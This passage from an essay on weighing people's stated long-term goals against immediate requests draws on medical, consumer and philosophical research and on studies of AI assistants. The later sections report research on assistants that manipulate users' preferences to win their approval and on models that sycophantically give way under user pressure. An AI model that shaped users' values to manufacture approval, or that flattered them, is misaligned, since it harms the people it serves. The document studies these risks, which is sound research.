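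Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies that asked a total of 5,711 patients about their wishes at least twice. The questions included whether they would want resuscitation, where they would like to die, and whether living longer mattered more to them than comfort. In ten of the studies, more than half of the patients changed an answer at least once. General goals were no more stable than preferences about particular treatments. Earlier reviews had found these wishes to be stable, but those reviews relied on studies that asked only twice, a short time apart.

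Some of this instability is probably random error. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if she changed any answer once, even if she changed it back, and used the highest figure where a study gave several. Suppose a patient never changes her mind about resuscitation but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, because she is tired or misreads the question. If researchers ask her n times, then

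chance of at least one apparent change = 1 − (0.9ⁿ + 0.1ⁿ)

With two interviews the chance is 18%, and with seven, the most used by any study in the review, it is 52%. The 10% is invented, but the review contains a similar pattern. Among the 15 better studies, each extra interview was associated with about seven percentage points more patients changing their wishes, while the length of the study made no clear difference. If wishes drifted steadily, they should change more in longer studies. But with so few studies, a real effect of time could easily have gone unnoticed.

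Other changes had recognisable causes. Cancer patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home, perhaps because they now knew what being in hospital was like. Patients who felt hopeless came to give more weight to comfort and less to living longer. In one study, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to shift towards wanting aggressive treatment, so later wishes are not always better informed than earlier ones.

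Murali and colleagues recommend spending less effort on recording wishes in advance and more on preparing patients and families to decide when the time comes. This makes sense for a patient who can still speak, but when she can't, an old statement may be the best evidence anyone has, even if there is a fair chance that she would have changed it. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, another review, reports that most research has involved white people living at home in North America or Europe. All but one of the studies it covers asked people to rate ready-made options, so their answers are subject to the framing effects of lists.

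### People who want their earlier wishes to win

Some patients ask doctors to follow an earlier wish over a later one even while they can still speak. During a severe episode of mania or depression, people with bipolar disorder may refuse treatment they would accept when well. In a *self-binding directive*, or Ulysses contract, a person agrees in advance to compulsory treatment during such an episode. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, explains that the person draws it up with their treatment team and can't revoke it in the circumstances it was written for. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023).

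In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021), Gergel, Das and colleagues surveyed people on a British charity's mailing list. Of the 932 people with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder who completed the survey, 77% thought a self-binding directive was a good idea, 13% were undecided and 10% were against it.

Among the 463 supporters who explained their answer, 89% said that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. One wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon." Many knew what they were agreeing to, since 63% of these supporters had been in hospital for their mental health and 36% had been compulsorily detained. Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 40% thought that their judgement during an episode was valid, and half had practical worries about writing or applying such a document.

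The 77% is not a reliable estimate for everyone with the disorder. Only about 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed the questionnaire or a parallel one for carers. The question began by saying that some people think such a statement is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. Respondents were also well enough to fill in a long survey, so they answered in the state of mind whose wishes a directive would put first. They were giving an opinion on the idea of a directive, so the survey can't show how people feel after doctors have enforced one against their will. Gergel and colleagues cite a few small studies in which a substantial proportion of patients later thought their compulsory treatment had been justified, but those patients had not necessarily asked for it in advance.

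Even supporters of Ulysses contracts face a problem with timing. Treatment helps most early in an episode, before the person has seriously harmed her finances, relationships or health, but she may still be able to decide for herself then. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that such contracts usually apply when the patient is most likely still legally competent. If so, doctors would be overruling a valid decision because of an older one.

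### Articles that people would ideally read

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) tested a program that recommended articles based on people's *ideal preferences*, meaning what they say they would ideally want, as opposed to what they feel drawn to. To train the program, the researchers had 898 people rate how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 articles and how much they would ideally want to read it.

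In the main experiment, 6,488 new people looked at 42 of these articles and said how likely they were to read each one or save it for later. From these answers, the program predicted which of the ten remaining articles each person would actually most want to read and which they would ideally most want to read. It then recommended one of those two articles or a random one. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the "actual" and "ideal" recommendations would have differed. Ratings run from 1 to 7.

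| Outcome | Article they actually wanted | Article they ideally wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Expected the recommendation to make them better off | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People were also willing to pay slightly more for the service when it followed their ideals ($2.19 a month, compared with $1.84). Everyone had to read the recommended article, even if they hadn't chosen it, so the higher ratings don't come from only keen readers reading it. The benefits were about the same whether or not people had chosen the article.

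In the first row, people chose between the recommended article and one picked at random from the ten, so 60% of those who got an "ideal" recommendation preferred the random one. On a real website, most of them would presumably have scrolled past the recommended article and got no benefit from it.

It is hard to tell whether readers really became better off. They answered immediately after reading, and nobody asked them again later. Before reading, the two groups differed by 0.69 points in how much better off they expected to be. Afterwards they differed by 0.71, so reading the articles hardly changed the gap. Someone who thinks she ought to read about personal finance will probably also say that an article about it did her good, so her rating would largely reflect that belief.

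The comparison also favoured ideals in two ways. First, the researchers had picked the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal wishes for them differed so much, and an ordinary news feed would contain fewer such articles. Second, the program was much better at finding articles people ideally wanted to read than ones they actually wanted to read. In a check on the training data, the "ideal" article scored 14.8 points out of 100 higher than its rival on how much people ideally wanted to read it, while the "actual" article scored only 4.4 points higher on how much they actually wanted to.

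Thinking that one should ideally read a particular article is also very different from declaring a long-term goal. A person can think it would be good to read two minutes of financial advice without having any long-term plans for her money.

### Feeds built from what users say they want

Similar experiments with social media rank posts by what users say they value. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Smitha Milli and colleagues took about twenty tweets for each user, gave each tweet 1 point if the user said she valued it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not value it, and kept the top ten. In a second version they took half a point off tweets hostile to a political out-group. A hostile tweet that the user valued still scored 0.5 and ranked above everything she was indifferent to, so the penalty only changed the order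 of tweets she had rated the same. The second version contained less angry, partisan and hostile material than Twitter's own ranking, a chronological one, or the ranking without the penalty.

This shows that a feed can follow users' stated preferences without becoming more divisive. The researchers re-ranked tweets that users had already judged and did not have them use the re-ranked feed, so the result can't show whether users would be happier with it.

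Two newer studies had users shape the feed themselves. In one, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged a news feed as they wanted it, and the researchers compared it with one designed to maximise engagement. The engagement feed had less in common with the users' feeds than with a random order. It tended to put first what users had put last, so it matched their stated wishes less well than a random order would have. The participants said they wanted politically diverse views, but the feeds they arranged by hand contained no more of them than the engagement feed did.

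How researchers ask people what they want also seems to matter. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), some participants described what they wanted in an interview, and others filled in a structured form. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed built from their answers to a baseline feed, and 29% preferred the baseline. Among those who used the form, the split was 33% to 28%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An assistant that learns people's goals through conversation might therefore serve them better than one that uses a settings page.

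*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested whether people could recognise a Twitter feed re-ranked by a value they held, such as security or achievement. The 141 participants saw the re-ranked feed beside their usual one and had to say which reflected that value more. Such a test is useful before offering a re-ranked feed, but it doesn't show whether people are better off for reading it.

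### When putting the earlier wish first works

The two Philippine banks differed most in what customers lost if they failed. Someone who chose a date for her SEED account and never paid in again got her first deposit back on that date, while someone who did the same with John's account lost it. Stricter terms also produced larger savings, so a designer can't have both the strongest effect and the smallest losses from failure. Modest targets may help with both. John mentions one experiment in which most people did keep their commitments, where data-entry workers faced large stakes but had set themselves cautious targets.

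Experience seems to make an earlier wish more trustworthy. Most supporters of self-binding directives had been through severe episodes and knew what they said and did in them. Many of John's customers had never tried to save every week. After one attempt, most of those who failed did not want to try again. Two thirds of those who succeeded did, and their second request is much better evidence than their first. Patients who state wishes about dying can't gain this experience in advance, which is one reason to keep asking them.

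It also matters whether other people can recognise when the earlier wish should prevail. A person with bipolar disorder can describe her warning signs, and her psychiatrist can look for them. No comparable sign distinguishes a gym member who stays away out of laziness from one who is getting a cold or has taken up swimming. Even in psychiatry, people disagree about the early stage of an episode, when the signs are weakest and acting on them would do the most good.

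Consent to be bound is necessary in most of these cases, but the gym contracts show that it isn't enough. People who accept a contract on the day it's offered may be responding mostly to the offer itself. The bank in John's study waited a week between the signature and the first deposit, and 45 of the 159 people who had signed never paid. Without that delay, some of those 45 might have paid and later defaulted.

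On this evidence, the novelist's assistant has little reason to refuse when she says she would like to go climbing. She has never finished a book, has not asked the assistant to hold her to this one, and shows no sign of illness. If she asked it to keep her Saturdays free for writing until Easter, and confirmed this a week later, the arrangement would resemble a SEED account with a fixed end date. It would end without any further decision from her, and if it were a mistake, she would have lost a few Saturdays.

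## Whether a mistaken forecast makes a goal mistaken

Suppose the novelist keeps her Saturdays for writing, finishes the book at thirty-nine and finds that the pleasure has gone within a month. It is tempting to say that she picked the wrong goal and that her assistant should have let her go climbing. The reasoning has three steps:

1. She expected a finished novel to make her happy for years.
2. It made her happy for a few weeks.
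3. So the novel was a poor goal.

Research on affective forecasts bears only on the first two steps. The third also depends on what makes a life go well, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Three views of what is good for a person

*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is the source of the usual classification of the rival views. On *hedonistic* theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On *desire-fulfilment* theories, it is the life in which she gets what she wants, and some versions count only what she would want if she knew the facts. On *objective list* theories, some things, such as knowledge or the development of her abilities, are good for her whether she wants them or not.

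The argument against choosing the novel is strongest if only good feelings matter. Even then, it holds only if something else would have felt better. If she overestimated how good climbing would feel as much as she did with the novel, she may still have chosen correctly.

It also matters which feelings count. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confused and euphoric. Parfit suggests that a hedonist can say Freud was in the better state of mind because he preferred it. On that version of hedonism, a novelist who would rather be absorbed and frustrated at her desk than relaxed on the sofa has a better Saturday at her desk, even if she scores lower on a mood questionnaire.

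If what matters is getting what one wants, a wrong forecast of how achieving a goal will feel usually doesn't make the goal mistaken, because people can get what they want without feeling any particular way. Parfit imagines a parent in exile who tried to give his children a good start and never learns that his mistakes ruined their lives. One of his strongest desires was to be a successful parent, so on this view his life has gone worse, although he feels no different. Similarly, a woman who wanted to write a good book and wrote one has got what she wanted, even if she feels flat afterwards. But if she wanted to write it only because she thought it would make her happy, her underlying desire was for happiness, and the wrong forecast does count against the goal.

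The main objection to this view is that it counts too many desires. You might hope that a sick stranger recovers, and she might do so years later without your ever hearing of it. It is hard to believe that this makes your life go better. Parfit therefore counts only desires about one's own life. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, objects that this leaves out the devoted fan whose team wins. The dispute hardly affects the novelist, because her goal is plainly about her own life.

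On the third view, her good depends on what she would want if she were informed. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered a demanding version, in which her good is what she would want now if she foresaw every consequence of each option and imagined them all vividly. A wrong forecast then makes her goal mistaken only if correcting it would change what she wants. Her assistant could partly test this by telling her that the delight of finishing tends to fade. If she still wants the book, her wrong forecast probably doesn't make her goal mistaken.

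Sidgwick went on to reject this account, because a well-informed person might still want something that is bad for her. Parfit illustrates the problem with a man, invented by John Rawls, who could do important work in mathematics but prefers to count blades of grass. Defenders can reply that no real, informed person would want that. Parfit finds the reply inadequate, because anyone who makes it concedes that the theory is wrong about the imagined man. An objective list avoids this problem, but an assistant that used one would be applying somebody else's idea of a good life to the novelist.

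### Knowingly choosing something other than happiness

If people chose goals only for how they expected to feel, the three views would rarely disagree in practice. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested whether people choose this way in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, which described pairs of options to 2,699 Americans. Most of them said both which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied. The two answers matched 83% of the time.

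They matched less often for the kind of decision students had named as important in their own lives. The table covers students at Cornell University, excluding those who expected to be equally happy either way.

| Choice | Chose the option they expected to be less happy with | Main direction |
|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 5% | None |
| More sleep or higher pay | 24% | Chose the pay |
| A selective college or a more sociable one | 25% | Chose the selective college |
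| Following a passion or a practical career | 38% | Chose the career |

Expected happiness was still the best single predictor of what people chose. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status helped explain the rest. Afterwards, only 7% of the students said any mismatch between their answers was a mistake, while 23% thought they would regret such a mismatch.

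Some psychologists, including Christopher Hsee, have called such mismatches mistakes, arguing that people give too much weight to things like pay and too little to enjoyment. The study offers some support for this. In all seven scenarios that included an option with more money, people chose that option more often than they expected it to make them happier. But a student who says her passion would make her happier and then picks the career is putting something else ahead of her happiness, not mispredicting it. Whether that is an error depends on which view of well-being is right, and Benjamin and colleagues leave that open.

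The choices were hypothetical, and asking the same people both questions may have encouraged them to answer differently. When separate groups answered each question, the average gap between choice and expected happiness fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points. Weak self-control doesn't seem to explain the results, because other aspects of life still mattered when the researchers analyzed what students would *want* themselves to choose instead of what they would choose.

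A person can be wrong about how a goal will make her feel even if she didn't choose it for that feeling. She could also be wrong about how much purpose or status it will bring, and studies that measure only happiness can't detect that.

### Desires about a whole life

Parfit distinguishes two ways of measuring how well someone's desires are fulfilled. A *summative* theory gives each desire a number for its strength, then adds the numbers for fulfilled desires and subtracts the numbers for unfulfilled ones. A *global* theory counts only desires about the person's whole life, or about some part of it considered as a whole.

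Suppose the novelist's desire for her book has a strength of 100, and her desire to stay in bed has a strength of 2 on each of 150 Saturdays. These numbers are invented.

Staying in bed every time: 150 × 2 − 100 = 200

Writing every time: 100 − 150 × 2 = −200

On the summative theory, her life goes better if she never writes. The global theory ignores the mornings and favours the book.

Parfit supports the global theory by imagining that someone offers you an addictive drug. After the first injection, you would wake every day with an overwhelming desire for another dose. The doses would be neither pleasant nor painful, and you would never run out. Most people would refuse the offer, although accepting it would give them thousands of strong desires and fulfil every one. A summative theory implies that the addiction would benefit them, while a global theory implies that it would not, because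 they would prefer not to be addicted.

He leaves out the daily cravings because people have already considered them in forming the global preference. This is the best philosophical case for putting a declared goal before a momentary request. If the novelist decided that she wanted the book knowing that she would often want to stay in bed, counting that wish again each morning would give it too much weight.

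Heathwood doubts the example. Parfit himself holds that an experience is pleasant if a person wants it while having it, so the injections would be pleasant. The "addict" would then be much like someone who craves coffee every morning and always gets it. She does wish she weren't addicted, but Heathwood compares this wish to an aversion to harmless pleasures left over from a strict religious upbringing. It would be best to lose the aversion, but if she can't, she should enjoy the pleasure and put up with the weaker wish. Some goals may be like this aversion. The novelist's resolve to work every weekend, for example, could come from a father who thought rest was laziness.

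A defender of Parfit can reply that a global preference deserves priority only if the person has taken the smaller desires into account. This makes the theory more plausible, but it weakens the case for giving priority to many actual goals. People tend to underestimate how long their projects will take and expect more free time than they will have, so they often have not considered what they will have to give up for the goal.

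Some requests also express more than a passing desire. A wish to skip one Saturday of writing is local, but when the novelist asks to give up her writing weekends for a climbing course, she may have compared two ways of spending the next few years. In that case, her request is as global as her goal.

### Whether a survey answer is a global desire

Parfit's definition is hard to apply to the goals people state in a survey or to an assistant. Heathwood points out that even Parfit's own youthful hope of becoming a philosopher was not about his whole life. "I want to finish a novel by forty" isn't about a whole life either. It can count as a desire about part of a life considered as a whole only if the person was thinking about the years the novel would take as well as the finished book.

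A person can rate a novel, a large family and a life of travel each 5 out of 5 for importance without asking whether they fit into one life. To express a global preference, she would have to compare, say, a decade in which she writes the book and has few free weekends with a decade of climbing and friends. Her answer to a shorter question is evidence of which she would prefer, but the more the question leaves out, the weaker the evidence.

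A question about life satisfaction may come closer. The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, argues in an essay on such measures that theories equating well-being with life satisfaction always agree with Parfit's global theory about how well someone's life is going. But a satisfaction rating concerns the life a person already has, so an assistant can't learn from it which of two future lives she would choose.

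### When the choice changes what she values

A global desire can change, sometimes because the person pursues it. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Cheragh, who has had a great novel in her head for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards so far that she would think it a bad book and wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Judged by later endorsement, either choice is a mistake, so her regret can't show which is better.

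In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) argues that two plausible ideas about well-being contradict each other in cases like this. The numbers below are from one of his examples, applied to the novelist. A positive number means she likes a life, a negative number means she dislikes it, and zero means she is indifferent.

| | Attitude to the climbing life | Attitude to the writing life |
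|---|---|---|
| If she becomes a climber | 0 | −2 |
| If she becomes a writer | 8 | 6 |

She prefers the climbing life whichever life she leads, which suggests that climbing is better for her. But a life is also plausibly good for someone if she likes it while living it. She likes her life if she is a writer and is indifferent to it if she is a climber, which suggests that writing is better for her.

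Bykvist gives up the idea that the writer's preferences between the two lives decide which is better for her. Bykvist instead judges each life by how the writer would feel about it while leading it, and ignores how she would feel about the other. On this view, the writer who envies climbers is still better off than she would have been as a climber who was indifferent to her own life. An assistant that asked her only whether she wished she had chosen differently would wrongly conclude that climbing would have been better for her.

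If the novelist knew that she would stop caring about her novel, she might stop wanting it now, and the conflict would disappear. Bykvist accepts this for desires that are *conditional on their own persistence*, meaning that a person wants something later only if she still wants it then. Most people probably want next year's holiday in this way. Ideals don't have this condition. Bykvist, for example, wants to be honest in the future even if he has stopped caring about honesty by then. So it matters whether the novelist wants to have written the book even if she no longer cares about writing at forty. If she doesn't, evidence that her values are likely to change counts directly against the goal; otherwise, it leaves her reason for pursuing the goal intact.

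Judging each life by how it feels from the inside awkwardly implies that a life you don't want now could be better for you than the one you have. Heathwood imagines a billionaire who offers to move you to a city you don't like, with a career and friends that don't interest you, and to give you a pill that gradually makes you want all of it. You would get more of what you wanted there than in your present life. Heathwood accepts that the new life would be better for you, but he would still refuse it. He doesn't think refusing is irrational, because a rational person need not always aim at what is best for herself. If he is right, the novelist can reasonably stick with her book even if she would be better off as a climber.

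Pettigrew's own solution is a weighted average of the values a person holds at different times. One of his examples is Aneri, who must choose between conservation work, which suits her present values, and the police, where she would probably come to value conformity more. Suppose that she rates conservation work 7 now and would still rate it 7 later. She rates police work 3 now but would rate it 8 once she was used to it. The figures are invented, and p is the weight on her present values:

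conservation work = 7

police work = 3p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 5p

The police job is the better choice only if p is below 0.2. She would need to give her future values more than four times the weight of her present ones to choose a job she now dislikes.

One objection is that an 8 from the future police officer may not mean the same as an 8 from Aneri today. Pettigrew considers several ways to make the two scales comparable, such as finding things both selves value equally. Choosing the weights is harder, and takes up the second half of his book. The goal weight in an assistant raises the same problem, and somebody other than Aneri may be choosing it.

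### Goals whose value she can't know yet

A person can weigh her future values only if she has some idea of what they will be. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that for some choices nobody can know this in advance. Someone who has never had a child can't know what being a parent will be like for her, and becoming one may also change what she cares about. She therefore can't choose rationally by imagining how each option would feel and picking the better one. On this view, a wrong forecast about such an experience is unsurprising, because she had no sound basis for making one.

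One objection is that she can ask other people. Pettigrew discusses using their answers within ordinary decision theory by treating the value of the experience as one more thing she is uncertain about. If answers from people like her suggest a 60% chance that parenthood will be worth 8 to her and a 40% chance that it will be worth 2, its expected value is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6, which she can compare with the expected values of her other options.

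Paul replies that someone who bases her life decisions on other people's averages is no longer choosing from her own point of view. She suggests that people can instead choose such an experience to discover what it is like and who they will become. That goal is coherent, and a disappointing result doesn't make it mistaken. If the novelist wanted to learn what writing a book would do to her, she has succeeded. But few people would give up years of weekends for discovery alone, and someone can accept Paul's reply and still use other people's experience as one source of evidence. The novelist has also spent many Saturdays writing, so much of what she has chosen is already familiar.

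In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes people who are trying to acquire a value they don't yet hold. A student may take a course in classical music because she wants to love it, although it mostly bores her now. She has a dim idea of what there is to love and knows that the idea is inadequate. Pettigrew gives a similar example, Giang, who is serious about everything and thinks joking is a waste of time. Giang would like to value frivolity a little more, so he considers spending more time with a friend who gets the balance right.

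Callard argues that it can be rational to act for the sake of a value one can't yet fully appreciate. A partial grasp is enough to start with, and part of the student's reason for taking the course is the fuller understanding she is working towards. On this view, her present boredom is poor evidence against the goal, and so is an inaccurate forecast, because she already expects her current idea of the music to be wrong.

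This reasoning can excuse any goal. If neither boredom now nor disappointment later counts against the goal, an assistant could protect the novelist's weekends forever. There should be some sign that she is learning to see what she hoped to, such as noticing things in other people's novels that she used to miss. If she sees nothing more in fiction after 60 Saturdays than she did at the start, her aspiration looks much less promising.

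### When the assistant shapes what she comes to want

Callard's student can say at the end of her course that she is glad she took it, but that later endorsement is weaker evidence if someone set out to produce it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she asks it to forget that and order fast food. If developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up content with her diet and approves of what the assistant did, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

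Carroll and colleagues study such cases with a mathematical model in which the assistant's actions can change the standard by which the person judges those actions. In one example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores minus 100 points by his original values but turns him into a believer, so each later one scores plus 100 by his new values. If the system adds up his reactions as they occur, the total is positive from the third exposure onwards, so it will convert him if it plans at least that far ahead. A system that counts only his final judgement has even more incentive to convert him, because it ignores his initial objection.

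Following the original goal forever doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's case of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served only his initial wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became. It could also stop him from changing his mind when he had good reason to.

The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds a flaw in each. Most can reward influence that the person might reasonably object to. The most cautious objective lets the assistant act only if every self the person could become would judge the result at least as good as if the assistant had done nothing. In Bob's case, that means the assistant does nothing. The examples are deliberately simple, so they show how each objective can fail but not how often it would. The model also assumes that everyone's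 preferences are known, which makes the problem easier than it would be in practice.

Teachers and friends also change what people want, often for the better, so it would be unreasonable to forbid all influence. Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept this in *Constructive Alignment* and propose limits on influence instead. They require that the person later endorse any change in her preferences. The assistant must also limit the size and speed of the change, avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate, avoid setting her short-term wants against her deeper values, and keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. These extra conditions would rule out some ways of manufacturing approval, such as misleading Alice about the risks of fast food and then citing her contentment as a success.

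The proposal is a sketch, with no system built on it. Kanwal and Tran leave open which changes in a person's values count as improvements. They would measure influence against a baseline, such as how the person's preferences would have developed with minimal intervention or, in education, with a human tutor.

That baseline is hard to establish for the novelist. She may be a contented writer at forty if her assistant praises every chapter, or a contented climber if it keeps mentioning how few people finish a novel, and she may sincerely thank it in either case. A provider could estimate how much its assistant shifts people's goals by randomly varying what it says to many users, but the provider couldn't tell the novelist what she would have come to want if the assistant had said something else.

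## How an assistant can weigh a goal against a request

The novelist's assistant has to respond to her request this evening, long before anyone can know whether the book or the climbing would have served her better. Developers don't publish a goal weight for their models, so for now the balance depends largely on habits the models picked up in training, such as giving way when a user keeps insisting. A simple formula from statistics suggests what a better rule would depend on. Researchers have also tested several ways to reduce the errors in what people say they want, mostly in shopping and other small choices.

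### How models respond when users push back

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) introduces GoalPref-Bench, a test of this conflict. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote its 250 scenarios from a template, on topics such as health and money. Each scenario gives a person a long-term goal, an immediate preference that conflicts with it, and some facts the person doesn't know, such as what the goal will require. In one, a person who likes extreme workouts also wants to avoid injury.

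They then had one copy of the model Qwen3 235B give advice to another copy, which played the user. For ten rounds, the simulated user asked for shortcuts, looked for reassurance and rejected any advice that took effort. After each round, another model judged whether the advice still served the goal. The odds that the advice had given way to the user's immediate preference rose by about 40% per round. Giving the adviser a short profile of the user made no difference. But when the simulated user argued from invented personal experience, the odds were about 4.6 times as high as with generic rebuttals. That would raise a 10% chance of giving way to 34%.

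Knowing about the user can also make a model more critical. Kelley and Riedl gave nine models 250 questions from people seeking personal advice online, with and without a user profile. The judge rated the answer written with a profile as more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only about 27% of comparisons. Deference to the user seems to come more from sustained personal pressure than from personal information.

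GoalPref-Bench assumes that the goal should take priority over the preference. The template describes the goal as something the person "genuinely" wants and treats serving the preference as sycophantic. A model that always favored the goal would get a perfect score, even if the user had good reason to change her mind in round three. The benchmark can therefore detect an assistant that abandons goals too easily, but not one that sticks to them for too long.

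This matters most for the personal rebuttals, because personal circumstances often make a change of plan reasonable. If the novelist says that her father is ill and she wants her weekends back, that should influence an assistant's advice. The judge also counted an answer as giving way if it stopped pushing for the difficult steps, so an assistant could fail for telling her plainly what she would lose and then accepting her decision, even though that is a good response. The adviser's instructions asked for a balanced answer that considered immediate concerns, so some of the drift may be the result of the model following its instructions.

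### How patient the models are themselves

Models also have their own tendencies to favor sooner or later rewards, which could affect their advice whatever weight a developer intended. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) had 12 models choose between small sums of money at different times, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. They told each model to be either future-oriented or present-oriented and measured how far its choices shifted. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 Mini came close to the largest shift the test could register, and GPT-4o's choices tended to move in the wrong direction. These models are now old, and the two that succeeded reason before they answer, as most leading models now do, so newer assistants may well follow such instructions better.

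*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports results from a standard 27-question test of patience. The test gives a discount rate, k, which is higher for less patient people:

value now = amount / (1 + k × days of delay)

The human comparison group had a k of 0.013, while Claude and Gemini both had 0.0016. At those rates, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 now to the people and about $95 to the models. An assistant that patient might give too little weight to how long she has to wait, and so favour the novel over the climbing course.

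However, *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used a wider range of sums and delays and found that most models' choices did not follow the expected pattern, in which a larger premium or a shorter delay makes waiting more attractive. The models' patience may therefore appear mainly on a well-known questionnaire that they could have seen in training. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) describes a way to adjust a model's patience by shifting its internal activity along a direction that separates short-term from long-term answers. The method was meant to also work on users' questions about taking money now or more money later. If training can cause similar shifts by accident, a developer could change how an assistant treats goals without choosing a goal weight.

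### A rule for the goal weight

Suppose a number from 0 to 10 describes how much keeping her writing weekends would really serve the novelist, by whichever standard one picks. Her declared goal and her request each give the assistant an estimate of that number, and each estimate contains an error. The *variance* of an estimate is the average squared size of its random error. If the goal gets weight w, the combined estimate has the variance

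V = w² × V(goal) + (1 − w)² × V(request)

This holds if the errors are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average, and independent, meaning that an error in one reveals nothing about the error in the other. V is smallest where its slope is zero:

2w × V(goal) − 2(1 − w) × V(request) = 0

w = V(request) / (V(goal) + V(request))

The best weight to give a user's goal is the request's share of the total error variance. The noisier her requests are, the more weight her goal should get. Statisticians use the same rule to combine readings from two instruments of different precision.

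The variances in this example are invented. If the request has a variance of 3 and the goal a variance of 1, the best weight for the goal is 3 / (1 + 3) = 0.75. The combined estimate then has a variance of 0.75, lower than that of the goal alone (1) or the request alone (3). Three years later, the goal's variance may have risen to 5 because the novelist may have changed. The best weight for the goal is then 3 / (5 + 3) = 0.375. If the assistant kept using 0.75, its estimate would have a variance of 3, the same as if it had ignored the goal.

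Requests also vary in quality. A request she has thought over should contain less error than one she makes late at night after a rejection letter. The table applies the resulting weights to the calendar example, in which she asks to clear her weekends for a climbing course.

| Situation | V(goal) | V(request) | Best goal weight | Action with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New goal, ordinary request | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | Leave the calendar as it is |
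| Three-year-old goal, ordinary request | 5 | 3 | 0.375 | Move the writing to weekday mornings |
| Three-year-old goal, well-considered request | 5 | 1.5 | 0.23 | Clear the weekends and book the course |
| Three-year-old goal, request made in distress | 5 | 9 | 0.64 | Move the writing to weekday mornings |

Always putting the goal first means setting w to 1. With independent errors, that is right only if the goal contains no error or the request is so noisy that it is worthless as evidence. Always following the request means setting w to 0, which is right only under equally extreme conditions.

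### Shared errors and unknown bias

The two errors may not be independent. If the novelist has just come home from a friend's book launch, she may overrate writing in everything she says that evening. The best weight then also depends on the *covariance*, C, which is positive when the errors tend to go in the same direction:

w = (V(request) − C) / (V(goal) + V(request) − 2C)

If the goal has an error variance of 1 and the request has 3, a covariance of 0.5 between their errors raises the goal's weight from 0.75 to about 0.83. It also raises the variance of the combined estimate from 0.75 to about 0.92, because two sources that share errors provide less information than two whose errors are independent. At a covariance of 1, the goal gets all the weight, because the request contains all of the goal's error plus some of its own and so adds nothing. Shared errors shift weight toward the more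 accurate source, which would be the request if the goal were old and unreliable.

Bias is a bigger problem. If the assistant knew she overrated her book by two points, it could subtract two. If it knows only that she is probably off by about two points in either direction, it has to add the square of the bias to the goal's variance. The variance becomes 1 + 2² = 5, so the weight falls to 0.375, as it did when the goal aged.

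Asking her sixteen times in the same words would cut the random part of the variance from 1 to about 0.06 but would not change the bias. An assistant that overlooked the bias would then raise the goal weight to 0.98, when the best weight is about 0.42. If her goal and her request both overrate the book by the same amount, say two points, any weighted average of them will also be two points too high, so changing the weight cannot help.

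An assistant would have to guess all these quantities, so a weight of 0.375 would be only as precise as those guesses. The rule is more useful for deciding whether the weight should rise or fall when a goal gets older or a request looks hasty. An assistant can also try to reduce the errors, and the best way to do that depends on where they come from.

### Asking in several ways and at several times

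The obvious remedy for errors that come from the wording of a question or the mood of the day is to ask again differently. Suppose each wording shifts the novelist's answer by an amount with a variance of 3, and her mood adds a variance of 1. The assistant can ask four questions, and it asks each on a different day.

Same wording four times: 3 + 1/4 = 3.25

Four wordings once each: 3/4 + 1/4 = 1

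Asking a question in four different wordings is thus much better than asking it four times in the same wording. But this works only if the wordings lead to errors in different directions, so it won't help if they all leave out the lost Saturdays.

Students who saw their conflicting answers about gambles side by side revised nearly half of them, but no comparable rule determines whether life goals are consistent. The case for asking varied questions about goals is based on the arithmetic and on known framing effects, not on a trial with an assistant.

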